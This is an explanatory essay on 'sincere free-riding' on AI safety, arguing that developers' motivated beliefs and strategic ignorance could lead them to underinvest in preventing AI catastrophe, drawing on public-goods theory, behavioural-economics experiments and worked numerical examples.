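# Motivated beliefs and strategic ignorance as causes of sincere free-riding on AI safety

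## What is sincere free-riding on AI safety?

Sincere free-riding on AI safety happens when a company or government does too little to prevent an AI catastrophe because its leaders sincerely believe that little is needed, and they believe this partly because doing more would be against their interests. A catastrophe here means harm on the largest scale, up to human extinction, caused by people misusing an advanced AI system or losing control of it. The idea combines older research by economists and philosophers on free-riding, which means leaving a shared burden to others, with research by behavioural economists on motivated beliefs, which people hold not only because of the evidence but also because the beliefs are pleasant, useful or give them an excuse.

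Sincere free-riding is a hypothesis about the people who build or govern AI, and nobody has shown that it describes them. Someone who plays down the danger may be lying, may have looked at the evidence without bias, or may be right.

### Safety effort as a public good

Safety effort is whatever a developer or state spends or forgoes to lower the chance of a catastrophe. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) listed what a company spends or gives up: money and staff for testing, research into a system's likely effects, some of the system's performance, and revenue from products it decides not to build. Delay may be a larger loss than any of these. If the first company to release a new kind of system wins the customers, data and talent, a careful company gives up that lead. They conceded that the lead may be worth little, since late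 entrants often do better than pioneers, and in that case a company loses less by being careful than it seems to.

The benefit of safety work goes to everybody. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, asked how far safety is a public good, meaning something that nobody can withhold from others and that one party can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. A stable climate is a standard example. The absence of an AI catastrophe has the same two properties, because a careful company's rivals survive along with it. Each firm or state bears the full cost of its own safety work but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so it will tend to invest less than would be best for all of them together.

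Some of the benefit of safety returns to the company that pays for it, because customers prefer products that work, and courts and regulators can punish failures. But these incentives are weaker for the largest disasters. Askell and colleagues point out that a company cannot lose more than it can pay, so it has reason to underweight disasters whose damages exceed that amount.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* says the problem arises when each member of a group benefits mainly from what the others contribute, a member probably loses more by contributing than they gain from it, and one member's choice has little effect on the choices of the rest. A contribution can be a payment or an act of restraint, as when a factory limits its pollution. AI safety calls for both, since a developer can fund research and can also hold a model back. The encyclopedia counts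 members who don't contribute as free riders only if others do, although the same temptation is at work when nobody contributes. A sincere belief that little is needed could lead to either result.

David Hume described the temptation to free-ride in 1739–40. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, because each "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense". He did not discuss whether people come to believe their own pretexts.

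Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, now describe their own position in these terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to imply that it would pause development if it could not keep the risks of its own models acceptable. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, citing a "collective action problem". The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists measures that the company will take whatever its rivals do, and separately lists more demanding measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund regretted parts of the change but agreed that the problem is real. On 30 November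 2026 OpenAI followed with *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal for shared safety standards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, labs would agree on limits to how capable AI becomes and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

None of this is sincere free-riding, because both companies say openly that the danger is real and that they would struggle to deal with it alone.

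### Four reasons for doing too little

An actor that contributes less than its share may be free-riding knowingly, which is the textbook case. It thinks the danger is serious and sees that its own effort would help, but leaves the work to others. A similar case is an actor that understands the risk and chooses to accept it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) allows that some operators might misjudge the size of the risk while others see it and decide that the gains are worth it. According to *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would let AI development continue as long as the probability of extinction stayed below 2 percent, partly because advanced AI might save humanity from other threats. That is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and one can disagree with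 it without accusing Aaronson of fooling himself.

Other actors may lie through strategic misrepresentation, which means stating a risk estimate they do not hold in order to gain by it. The best-documented cases come from construction. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes the Sydney Opera House. Politicians set its first budget at seven million Australian dollars to win approval before an election. The state premier then told the builders to make enough progress that no successor could stop them. The building opened ten years late and cost 102 million. An AI developer that did the same would give regulators a lower estimate of danger than the one it held internally.

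A person with a motivated belief need not privately hold a more accurate one. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) argue that people trade off, usually without noticing, how accurate a belief is against how desirable it is to hold. They describe three types of self-deception. A person can avoid sources that may hold bad news (strategic ignorance), receive the news but fail to take it in, or do something bold and then treat the boldness as proof that all is well. Strategic ignorance can protect people from dread, as when many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal illness, decline a free, accurate and anonymous test. In the cases most relevant to free-riding, people use ignorance to avoid a duty. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Ignorance by choice*, describe how people avoid learning what their actions do to others so as to have an excuse for selfishness.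 Experimenters use the term "moral wiggle room" for uncertainty that lets a person act selfishly and still seem fair.

Some actors simply arrive at a low estimate of the risk. They may have made an ordinary mistake. Askell and colleagues worried that a company might underinvest because it was overconfident about its system, and such overconfidence need not serve any interest. Their estimate may also reflect where they come from, since *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that perceptions of AI risk vary around the world. Or they may be correct, in which case they owe little and are not free-riding.

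These four reasons can look identical from the outside. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's earlier policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. They do not claim that anybody gave in to that incentive. But suppose a developer under such a policy judged a borderline model to be below the threshold. Its staff might have known better and kept quiet, talked themselves into the judgment, or skipped the test that would have settled the question. The model might also really have been below the threshold.

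### Five actors and one possibly dangerous system

A convenient belief can have effects that selfishness alone cannot, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there are five actors, each of which would lose 100 in a catastrophe. An actor gives up 2 to make a safety effort, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 if the system under development is dangerous. The probability that the actor assigns to the system being dangerous is *p*.

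The effort then returns *p* × 0.1 × 100, or 10*p*, to the actor who makes it. That exceeds the cost of 2 when *p* is above 0.20. But each of the other four actors gains the same amount, so the group's total return is 50*p*, which exceeds 2 when *p* is above 0.04.

| Believed probability of danger (*p*) | Return to the actor | Return to all five | Cost | What the actor concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
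| 0.30 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 2 | Worth paying, even alone |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2 | Good for the group, bad for me |
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2 | A waste for everyone |

Above 0.20, self-interest is enough. Blomquist and colleagues mention that great powers might act as a "privileged group", with enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. The top row is an example of this.

Ordinary free-riding occurs when *p* is between 0.04 and 0.20. At *p* = 0.10, an actor does best if the other four contribute and it does not, because it gains 4 and spends nothing. If all five contribute, each gains 5 and spends 2, for a net gain of 3. If nobody contributes, each gets nothing, while a lone contributor has a net loss of 1. Holding back is therefore the selfish choice whatever the others do, but everyone who makes it can see that the group would be better off if they contributed, and most people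 feel uneasy about that.

If the actor comes to believe that *p* is 0.03 instead, its unease goes away because its interest and its duty no longer conflict. Safety effort looks like a waste of money, and those who demand it look alarmist. The actor's estimate has moved by only seven percentage points, and nobody knows how to measure *p* with any precision.

A selfish actor would not contribute voluntarily at either *p* = 0.10 or *p* = 0.03, but the lower estimate changes its attitude to an agreement. At *p* = 0.10, even a thoroughly selfish actor should welcome a rule that binds all five, because the rule is worth a net 3 to it. At *p* = 0.03, the same rule brings in 1.5 and costs 2, so the actor will oppose it in good faith. If the true probability is 0.10 and all five actors' estimates have drifted below 0.04, they give up a joint gain of 15 and think that they have avoided a loss. A sincere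 free-rider may therefore see no reason to sign a treaty that a knowing free-rider could still join.

The numbers are invented, and two of the example's simplifications matter. First, it counts only the five actors' losses, which makes the sceptic's case look stronger than it is, because most of the people a catastrophe would hurt don't build AI. If outsiders stand to lose another 1,500 in total, the threshold below which effort is wasted falls from 0.04 to 0.01. Second, the example assumes that efforts add up. AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* describes public goods that work differently. Some depend on the best single effort, as with deflecting an asteroid, and others depend on the weakest. If AI safety depends on the weakest effort, one developer's caution achieves little while a reckless rival carries on, and the convenient belief that restraint would change nothing could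 be true.

### Why the cause matters

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute bad forecasts to honest delusion, deception or bad luck, and they recommend different remedies for the first two. They recommend transparency, accountability and better incentives to counter deception, and the "outside view" to counter delusion. Planners who take the outside view set aside the details of their own project and look at how a large class of similar projects turned out.

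In AI, a leaked memo, an audit or a witness under oath can expose the gap between a bluffer's private and public estimates. An honest sceptic has no such gap, but can be shown evidence. *Delusions of Success* (2013), a comment for the *Harvard Business Review*, argues that honestly deluded executives will want to get their forecasts right, which makes them easier to help than executives who falsify their figures.

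A motivated believer may resist both treatments. They have no hidden memo to expose, because their private and public estimates agree. They also have little desire to get the forecast right, because acting on a correct forecast would require sacrifices. Bénabou and Tirole expect such beliefs to withstand many kinds of evidence, and they report that education and analytical skill often make people better at explaining away unwelcome facts. They treat anger at a direct challenge as a sign of a motivated belief, since someone who was merely mistaken would have no reason to mind more data. The outside view is also of limited use, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to take a base rate. However, Bénabou and Tirole predict that motivated beliefs change with what people stand to gain or lose. If that holds for AI, reducing the sacrifices that caution requires could change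 what people believe about danger as well as what they do.

The construction research also gives reason not to assume self-deception too quickly. *Delusions of Success* reports a test of technical, economic, psychological and political explanations for biased transport forecasts. The political explanation, deliberate misstatement under pressure, fitted best. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that bias comes mainly from honest optimism in small projects and from misrepresentation in big strategic ones. Frontier AI projects are among the biggest and most strategic, so by that reasoning bluffing should be the first suspicion.

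Häggström raises a different difficulty, calling it "untenable" to suppose that the heads of the leading AI companies act recklessly because they are unaware of the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25 percent in 2023, and both signed a public statement on extinction from AI that year. Häggström suggests other motives: the belief that someone else will build the technology anyway and that one's own company had better get there first, a "we can handle it" culture, and commercial pressure.

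This rules out the simplest form of the hypothesis, that the leaders of these companies have persuaded themselves there is no danger. A subtler form remains possible, because the first three of Häggström's motives are themselves convenient beliefs. In the example, an actor who puts *p* at 0.25 should pay for safety out of self-interest alone. But suppose it also believes that rivals will press ahead regardless, so that its own effort lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 instead of 0.1. The combined return to all five actors is then 1.25, less than the cost of 2. That actor can talk sincerely about extinction in public and still feel no obligation to slow down.

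## Why would anyone come to hold a convenient false belief about danger?

In older economic models, nobody could gain from being wrong, because accurate information helps people choose and they can ignore it if it is useless. Bénabou and Tirole object that people also enjoy or suffer from what they believe. Economists call this satisfaction or distress belief-based utility, and they call the part that comes from expecting good or bad outcomes anticipatory utility. Someone who expects a disaster suffers equally in advance whether or not it happens. A false belief can spare them this distress, but it leads to worse decisions.

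### Workers who decide that a dangerous job is safe

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens published an early model of this trade-off in 1982. They drew on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they doubt a choice they have already made. Dickens (1986), in *Crime and Punishment Again*, describes experiments in which adults told children not to play with an attractive toy, threatening some with severe punishment and others with mild punishment. When the children saw the toy again several weeks later, without any threat, those who had faced the mild threat were less likely to play with it. The usual explanation is that they lacked a strong outside reason to obey, so they persuaded themselves that the toy was not much fun.

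Akerlof and Dickens applied the idea to hazardous work in a two-period model, which Brunnermeier and Parker summarise in *Optimal Expectations* (2005). Workers first choose an industry, with accurate beliefs about its hazards. Those who choose a dangerous one then live with fear, which they can reduce by lowering their estimate of the risk. When they later have a chance to invest in safety equipment, they believe the lower estimate, so they may think equipment that was worth buying at the true odds is a waste of money.

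For example, suppose (the numbers are invented) that a worker has a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost 100, and that equipment costing 6 would prevent it. The equipment is worth buying because it saves an expected 10. But suppose that each percentage point of risk the worker believes in also causes 1 unit of fear while the worker waits for the equipment. A worker who believes the true risk loses 16 in total, 10 from fear and 6 for the equipment. One who believes the risk is 6 percent, just enough to justify the purchase, loses 12. One who believes the job is perfectly safe feels no fear and buys nothing, so the expected loss is 10, the smallest of the three. A law requiring the equipment would reduce the loss to 6, the price of the equipment, because the worker could go on believing the job was safe.

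The model assumes that workers foresee their own self-deception when they choose a job. Dickens admits that this seems to conflict with self-deception being unconscious, but argues that unconscious decisions can still serve a person's interests and that the assumption makes the model easier to explain. In his own model of crime, self-deception can occur in a wider range of cases if people cannot foresee and resist it.

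In that model, the same process can also favour restraint. People who face moderate penalties are not quite sure that honesty pays, so they convince themselves that crime is worth little. Under a harsher penalty they don't need that belief, so more of them steal when they get an easy opportunity. In Dickens's numerical example, raising the penalty by slightly under half increases the crime rate from 4 percent to about a third. By the same logic, a company that voluntarily held back a product might come to exaggerate the danger it had avoided.

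Real workers seem to know more than the simplest version of the model implies. Econlib, an online economics library, describes a study that asked 496 workers about the hazards of their jobs. In the safest industries, such as women's outerwear, 24 percent considered their jobs dangerous, compared with 100 percent in the most hazardous, such as logging and meat products. According to *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, a 1984 article, workers who perceive a hazard also earn more. So the loggers had not persuaded themselves that logging was safe, though they may still have underestimated how dangerous it was, which a yes-or-no answer would not reveal. AI executives who say openly that their technology is dangerous may also underestimate the danger.

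### How far a comfortable belief can stray

Brunnermeier and Parker asked how wrong a person's beliefs would be if they were set to maximize lifetime happiness. In their model, expecting good things makes a person happier today, but their happiness tomorrow depends on what actually happens. They found that a little optimism almost always makes a person happier overall. The comfort grows in proportion to the error, but a small error does almost no harm, because a decision that is almost right is almost as good as the best one.

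Suppose someone gains 10 units of comfort for each percentage point by which they underestimate a risk, and the resulting mistakes do harm equal to the square of the error. Underestimating by one point brings 10 units of comfort and 1 unit of harm. Five points bring 50 units of comfort and 25 of harm, which is the largest net gain. At ten points, the comfort and harm cancel out. If the mistakes were ten times as harmful, the best error would be only half a point. This is why Brunnermeier and Parker expect people to be more accurate when they have more to lose from a biased belief.

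When a task takes effort, the most comfortable belief is that the effort isn't needed. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* describes a case where someone has to work to close a gap, though luck may also close some of it. The best choice is to close half the gap through effort. A person free to believe whatever feels best would expect luck to close the whole gap, so they would do nothing and be perfectly content until they saw the result.

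Wishful thinkers can be optimistic about different things. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, identical investors trade a risky asset that has a 75 percent chance of doing well. Of these, 78 percent put the chance at 82 percent and buy the asset, while the other 22 percent put it at 38 percent, bet against the asset and look forward to its fall. Someone who has staked a career on AI being dangerous could similarly have a motive to overestimate the danger.

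Reality limits how far people can believe what suits them. Brunnermeier and Parker's agents can treat a possible event as impossible, but they can't believe that something impossible will happen, such as winning a lottery without a ticket. *Wishful Thinking*, a related model, adds a penalty for beliefs that are far from an objective observer's. The penalty reflects how likely someone comparing the two beliefs would be to reject the wishful one. Believing that a danger has a probability of 0.03 incurs a penalty several times larger if the truth is 0.30 than if it is 0.10. Because there have been no AI catastrophes so far, the evidence is unlikely to contradict someone who is optimistic about AI.

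### Why people want such beliefs and how they get them

A theory of self-deception has to explain how people can deceive themselves when, as the deceivers, they would have to know the truth. Brunnermeier and Parker avoid the problem by treating the bias as hard-wired and unconscious. Bénabou and Tirole, building on a model they published in 2002, treat a person as an earlier self and a later self. The earlier self receives some news and decides, often without noticing, what to do with it. The later self acts on whatever information remains, and feels pleasure or distress from it until the truth comes out.

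The earlier self may have several reasons to distort the news. One is comfort, since good prospects are pleasant to think about. Another is motivation, because people who would otherwise give up on a long project work harder if they overrate their chances. An AI safety team might persist with a difficult problem for that reason. The belief may also protect a person's self-image. An engineer who keeps building a product that they think might kill people has to wonder what kind of person would do that, and believing the product is safe removes the question. Self-image is the motive most closely connected to free-riding, because it depends on whether a person is doing their share.

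To satisfy these wants, people pay less attention to bad news, interpret it generously or forget it. Bénabou and Tirole treat these as having equivalent effects, although they involve different processes in the brain. People must not see too clearly that they are distorting the news, but Bénabou and Tirole judge that "the thinnest of veils will often suffice". Even people who know that they tend to overlook bad news trust their own optimism only a little less, and some of it survives because they can't fully reconstruct what they overlooked.

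People also have a stronger motive to deceive themselves about bad news when they have invested more in something that they can't easily sell and that will be valuable only if the news is wrong. Bénabou and Tirole give houses, specialised skills and religious commitments as examples. Owners who persuade themselves that the news is wrong want to invest more, which strengthens the motive further. *Priors and Desires* models a similar loop. A person's choice determines which outcomes would be good for them, those outcomes then seem more likely, and the choice looks wiser. A developer that has spent billions on data centres benefits if powerful AI turns out to be safe, so it has a stronger motive to believe this than if it had spent the money on something else.

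### When a false belief costs nothing

How much a false belief harms the believer depends on how much their own decision matters. Caplan, in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, starts from the fact that one vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study policy. Economists call this rational ignorance. But ignorance alone would lead voters to make random mistakes and keep an open mind, and Caplan sees them err in the same direction with great confidence. He concludes that they also avoid the effort of thinking critically, which he calls rational irrationality. In *The Contributions of William T. Dickens*, he names the 1982 model as a major influence on the idea.

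Caplan gives the example of a surgeon who would like to believe he can operate safely when drunk. He doesn't adopt the belief because it would bring lawsuits and drive away patients. But he can vote on the basis of equally bad economics without facing any such consequences. In another of Caplan's examples, a trade policy would make every voter $1,000 poorer, but each gets $10 worth of satisfaction from believing in it. Holding the belief leaves a voter better off as long as the chance of casting the deciding vote is below 1 percent. If everyone reasons this way, the policy passes and each voter ends up $990 worse off.

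The five actors from the earlier example face a similar calculation. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe and can spend 2 on an effort that lowers its probability by 0.1 if the system is dangerous. Suppose one of them believes the probability of danger, *p*, is 0.03, and therefore does nothing. The table compares this choice with what it would have done had it known the truth, assuming the other four don't change their behaviour.

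| True *p* | What an accurate, selfish actor does | What the false belief costs the actor | What it costs the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | Makes the effort | 3 − 2 = 1 | 12 |
| 0.50 | Makes the effort | 5 − 2 = 3 | 20 |

Between 0.04 and 0.20, a selfish actor loses nothing material by holding the false belief, so any comfort from the belief makes it worth holding. At 0.30 the actor loses 1, because the belief leads it to give up an effort that would have used 2 and returned 3. The others lose twelve times as much, but their loss doesn't make the actor any more careful about what it believes.

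The actor loses nothing by holding the false belief only if there is no agreement to sign. At *p* = 0.10, the belief leads the actor to oppose a binding rule that would bring it a net gain of 3. If the rule needs all five signatures, the actor loses the full 3. If its opposition would decide the outcome only one time in ten, the expected loss is 0.3. Rational irrationality should therefore be most common among actors who have little influence over an agreement.

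Caplan assumes that people sense, on some level, what they stand to lose from their errors. Murphy (2016), in *The willingness-to-pay for Caplanian irrationality*, argues that they will hold irrational beliefs even when the loss is noticeable. Some of Murphy's examples, such as paying extra for local produce, could be matters of taste. Parents' refusal to vaccinate their children is harder to explain as taste, since the belief behind it puts their own family at risk.

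### Does this describe people who build AI?

A leading AI developer's decisions, unlike a single voter's, may change the outcome. Its leaders and staff would also die in the worst catastrophes. Both facts seem to give them strong reasons to judge the danger accurately, but the prospect of dying can also make denial more attractive.

In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) uses *s* for how strongly people feel future gains and losses while they wait for them. If *s* is 0.2, expecting to lose 10 feels like losing 2 now. He notes that *s* is larger when the wait is longer. To add dread to the five-actor example, suppose a dangerous system causes a catastrophe with probability 0.5 if nobody makes an effort, and that the other four actors do nothing. The true *p* is 0.30.

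An accurate actor makes the effort, which leaves a 12 percent chance of catastrophe and an expected loss of 12. An actor who believes that *p* is 0.03 does nothing and expects to lose only 1.5. The false belief reduces the anticipated loss by 10.5 but leaves the actor materially worse off by 1. Whether the comfort outweighs that material loss depends on *s*, which measures how much the actor minds the prospect of disaster. If *s* is 0.05, the comfort is worth about 0.5 and the actor is better off with the accurate belief, but if *s* is 0.2, the comfort is worth 2.1 and the actor is better off with the false one.

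Now suppose the actor is so far ahead that its effort lowers the probability by 0.4 instead of 0.1. Denial now leaves it 10 worse off, because it gives up a benefit of 12 to save 2. The effort also reduces the expected loss to 3, so there is less to deny. Even with *s* at 0.2, the comfort of the false belief is worth only 0.3. Such an actor would make the effort out of self-interest at any *p* above 0.05. Dread should therefore lead to denial mainly among those who can do little about the danger, and a developer with a secure lead should judge the danger more accurately than one that expects its rivals to carry on regardless.

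People sometimes avoid bad news even when they could act on it. Bénabou reports that many refuse even anonymous tests for HIV, which, unlike Huntington's disease, is treatable. A developer's leaders may likewise not want to know about a risk, even if the developer could reduce it.

Most employees of an AI company are closer to the voter than to the company, because one engineer's opinion about extinction hardly changes the chance of it. The engineer has reason to dread dying with everyone else, but being right about the danger would not save them. Some effects of a belief also don't depend on whether it is true, and *Why and When Beliefs Change* includes feelings and material gains and losses among these. For the engineer, they might include a salary and the good opinion of colleagues.

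The 2008 financial crisis offers some evidence about insiders who share in the losses. Bénabou cites research showing that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell when prices fell. Banks that issued these securities also kept many of them and lost heavily. Their analysts understood fairly well what a fall in house prices would do, but thought one very unlikely. These people had their own money at stake, so their optimism was probably sincere. However, they may have been honestly mistaken, or have gone into the business because they already believed in it.

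Dread gives people a motive to believe that the risk is low or that their own safeguards will work. It can't explain why they would believe that their restraint would change nothing, since that would mean the danger remains and they are helpless to reduce it. That belief most plausibly appeals to people because it lets them carry on without thinking badly of themselves.

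## Do people's beliefs really bend toward their interests?

People who are optimistic about a danger may have seen different evidence from pessimists, or may have chosen their work because they already thought it was safe. Experimenters avoid both problems by randomly choosing who would gain from a belief, showing everyone the same evidence and, usually, paying for accurate answers. If the groups still believe different things, their different interests are the likely cause. These experiments have produced clear distortion in some settings and none in others.

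### Good and bad news about oneself

Bayes' rule is the formula for how far evidence should move a belief. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that they scored in the top or the bottom half on an intelligence test, and then gets a message that is right three times out of four. Their belief that they are in the top half should rise to 75 percent if the message is good and fall to 25 percent if it is bad. Someone who moves to 70 percent after good news but only to 40 percent after bad news has given the bad news too little weight.

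In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) gave people several rounds of information about how their intelligence and looks ranked against others'. Participants followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news they adjusted their beliefs too little and their answers were much harder to predict. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, by Möbius, Niederle and colleagues, 656 undergraduates received feedback on an intelligence test. They responded too weakly to both good and bad news, but especially to bad news. When the experiments were run with information that had no bearing on anyone's self-image, Eil and Rao found no bias, and Möbius and colleagues found much less of it.

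People may also accept bad news at first but give it less weight over time. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), the economist Florian Zimmermann told people how they had done on an intelligence test compared with others, then asked how well they thought they had done, either immediately or a month later. Good and bad news had similar effects on beliefs at first, but after a month much of the effect of the bad news had faded, while the effect of the good news remained. A disappointing safety test might likewise worry a developer's staff at first but trouble them much less when they decide on a release months later, although a company, unlike a participant in the study, keeps records.

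Bénabou cites similar evidence about professionals. Mutual fund managers traded more actively after a year of beating the market, but did not become more cautious after a bad one. Their funds tended to do worse after the good years.

Coutts disputes that self-regard explains such patterns. He compared how people respond to news about their own performance, news that affects their earnings, and news that does not matter to them. They responded unevenly in all three cases, and to the same degree. An uneven response is therefore not enough to show a motive, since it also occurs with neutral news. Eil and Rao, and Möbius and colleagues, also used neutral comparisons, so their findings conflict with his, and later experiments have not settled the matter.

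### Hope of gain and fear of loss

An AI company has money at stake as well as pride. In 2011 the economist Guy Mayraz tested whether money is enough to change a forecast. He showed people charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. The "farmers" would earn more if that price was high, and the "bakers" would earn more if it was low. He also paid both groups for accuracy, but the farmers still predicted higher prices than the bakers. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez tried to repeat the result in 2022 but found the opposite: participants seemed pessimistic.

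Most other tests have also found no bias toward believing in hoped-for gains. Barron found that people treated good and bad news about their chance of winning money alike. *Desirability and information processing* (2017) reports the same for a desirable event that had nothing to do with participants' abilities. A 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found that people tend to predict the outcome they want, but it did not find that they assign it a higher probability. That distinction matters for AI because much of the argument is about probabilities.

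Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) suspected that laboratory studies of wishful thinking had focused on the wrong emotion. Nearly all of the studies had offered participants something to hope for, whereas most everyday examples involve a threat, such as an illness. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* reports their five experiments with 1,714 people.

In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam, wired to a device that could give them an electric shock, saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. One direction meant a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds, and the experimenters varied which direction that was. Participants' answers could not prevent the shock, so they could earn the most by reporting what they had seen. They correctly identified 72.3 percent of the harmless patterns and 68.6 percent of the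 threatening ones. In three online experiments that replaced the shock with a loss of money, the gap ranged from 4 to 17 percentage points. Across all four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1 percent of harmless patterns and 69.8 percent of threatening ones.

Engelmann and colleagues derived their predictions from a model that, like Brunnermeier and Parker's, weighs the comfort of a belief against the harm it does:

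*W* = 2*σqZ* / (*M* + 2*λ*)

Wishful thinking (*W*) is measured as how much more confident people are in the right answer when a pattern is harmless than when it is threatening. It should grow with a person's sensitivity to dread (*σ*), the chance of a shock (*q*) and how unpleasant the shock is (*Z*). It should shrink when the reward for accuracy (*M*) is larger, or when clearer evidence makes self-deception harder (*λ*).

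The prediction about clarity held, since the gap was larger for harder patterns in all four experiments. But raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious without reliably making them more wishful. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 10 pence to £8 left the gap unchanged at about 17 points. A larger reward helped only in the fourth experiment, where people had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. Those who worked harder for the larger reward became more accurate and less wishful.

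This counts against the idea that people deceive themselves less when doing so would harm them more. High stakes seem to reduce self-deception only when they make people look harder and looking harder reveals something. Some questions about AI are like the dots, because a developer can run more tests on an existing model. Whether a much more capable future system would escape control is more like the striped pattern, because nobody can yet examine such a system at length.

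In the fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the same outcomes as either losses or gains. Participants thought wishfully about losses but leaned toward pessimism about gains. If this carries over to AI, the prospect of large profits would distort beliefs less than the fear of disaster or of losing what a company has already invested. Unlike the participants, who had no control over the shock, a developer has some control over the danger.

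### Uncertainty as an excuse

In those experiments, people's wishful thinking harmed nobody else. Emily Haisley and Roberto Weber studied something closer to free-riding in 2010. They offered people a choice between a fairer division of money and one that favoured themselves and left the other person with a lottery. More people took the selfish option when the odds of the lottery were unknown than when they knew the odds were even. When the odds were unknown, people also thought the lottery was worth more to the other person. This effect disappeared if they had first dealt with similar lotteries in a setting where they had no selfish choice to excuse.

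In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016), Christine Exley found a related pattern in people's attitudes to risk. Her participants chose between certain and risky payments, some for themselves and some for a charity. They treated risks to themselves and to the charity about the same when their interests didn't conflict with the charity's, but when they did conflict, participants became less willing to accept a risk that the charity would get nothing and more willing to accept the same risk for themselves. Both shifts led them to choose the money for themselves more often.

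Exley's participants knew the odds, so their choices did not depend on misjudging them. A developer could similarly agree with its critics about how likely a safety measure is to work, call it too uncertain to justify the expense, and then accept equally poor odds on a new product.

### A climate experiment that found nothing

In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (2024), Lasse Stoetzer and Zimmermann later tested whether people use doubts about science in the same way. They recruited 4,000 American adults who matched the population in age, sex, income, region and education. A scientific journal accepted their plan before they collected the data, so they could not choose their hypotheses or analyses after seeing the results.

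Some participants learned that $20 would go to an organisation that fights climate change unless they chose to keep it. Others could only divide the $20 between two such organisations, so they had nothing to gain. Participants knew that the experimenters would carry out the decisions of one person in ten. Both groups then guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming, and could earn up to $4 for accuracy. If people make excuses for themselves, those who could keep the money should have guessed a higher number.

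They guessed lower, 33.3 compared with 35.6, a difference small enough to be chance. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 5.3 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Even a small average shift in the self-serving direction is therefore unlikely. By comparison, among people with nothing to gain, Republicans guessed 13 points higher than Democrats.

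Two further tests also came out negative. In separate groups, Stoetzer and Zimmermann offered a choice between an accurate video about climate change and one that played it down. About half chose the slanted video, whether or not they had been able to keep the money. Knowing in advance that the slanted video would be available also did not make people clearly more selfish. About 44 percent of those who knew kept the money, compared with 41 percent of those who did not know.

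A lack of temptation is unlikely to explain these results, because about four in ten people took the money. But Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest that people may think harming the climate is acceptable and so need no excuse. People who refused the money may also have become more convinced that the problem was serious, hiding an opposite shift among those who took it. An unplanned analysis gave this some support, since guesses in the lower half of the range were lower among people who could have kept the money. People could also excuse themselves with a belief that nobody asked about, such as that the organisation would waste the $20.

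The other possibility they raise is that political identity has such a strong hold on climate beliefs that $20 can't compete with it.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, studied a political interest of this kind. They proposed that people doubt a problem more when they dislike the remedy that usually comes with it. For example, someone who opposes government regulation hears that the climate is warming and that the answer is a carbon tax. If the warming is real, they face pressure to accept the tax. They can relieve that pressure by deciding the warming is exaggerated, even though the merits of a tax don't affect how much the temperature will rise.

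Opinion polls can't show whether people's beliefs bend toward their interests, because people who doubt climate change and oppose climate policy may have come to either view first. Campbell and Kay therefore varied the remedy while keeping the problem the same. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a scientific statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit during the century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, and others about one based on the free market, such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 22 percent of those who read about regulation expected the temperature to rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55 percent of those who read about the free-market remedy. Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy.

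Campbell and Kay did not conclude that conservatives are unusually hostile to science. In another of their studies, supporters of gun control gave lower estimates of how common violent crime was when the proposed remedy was to loosen gun laws so that people could defend themselves.

If solution aversion applies to AI, the remedies attached to a warning should affect whether people believe it. A warning about loss of control may come with a call to pause development, license developers or spend more on research. The evidence for the danger is the same in each case, but a pause would cost a frontier developer far more than extra research spending would. Its staff should therefore find the warning least convincing when it comes with a call for a pause.

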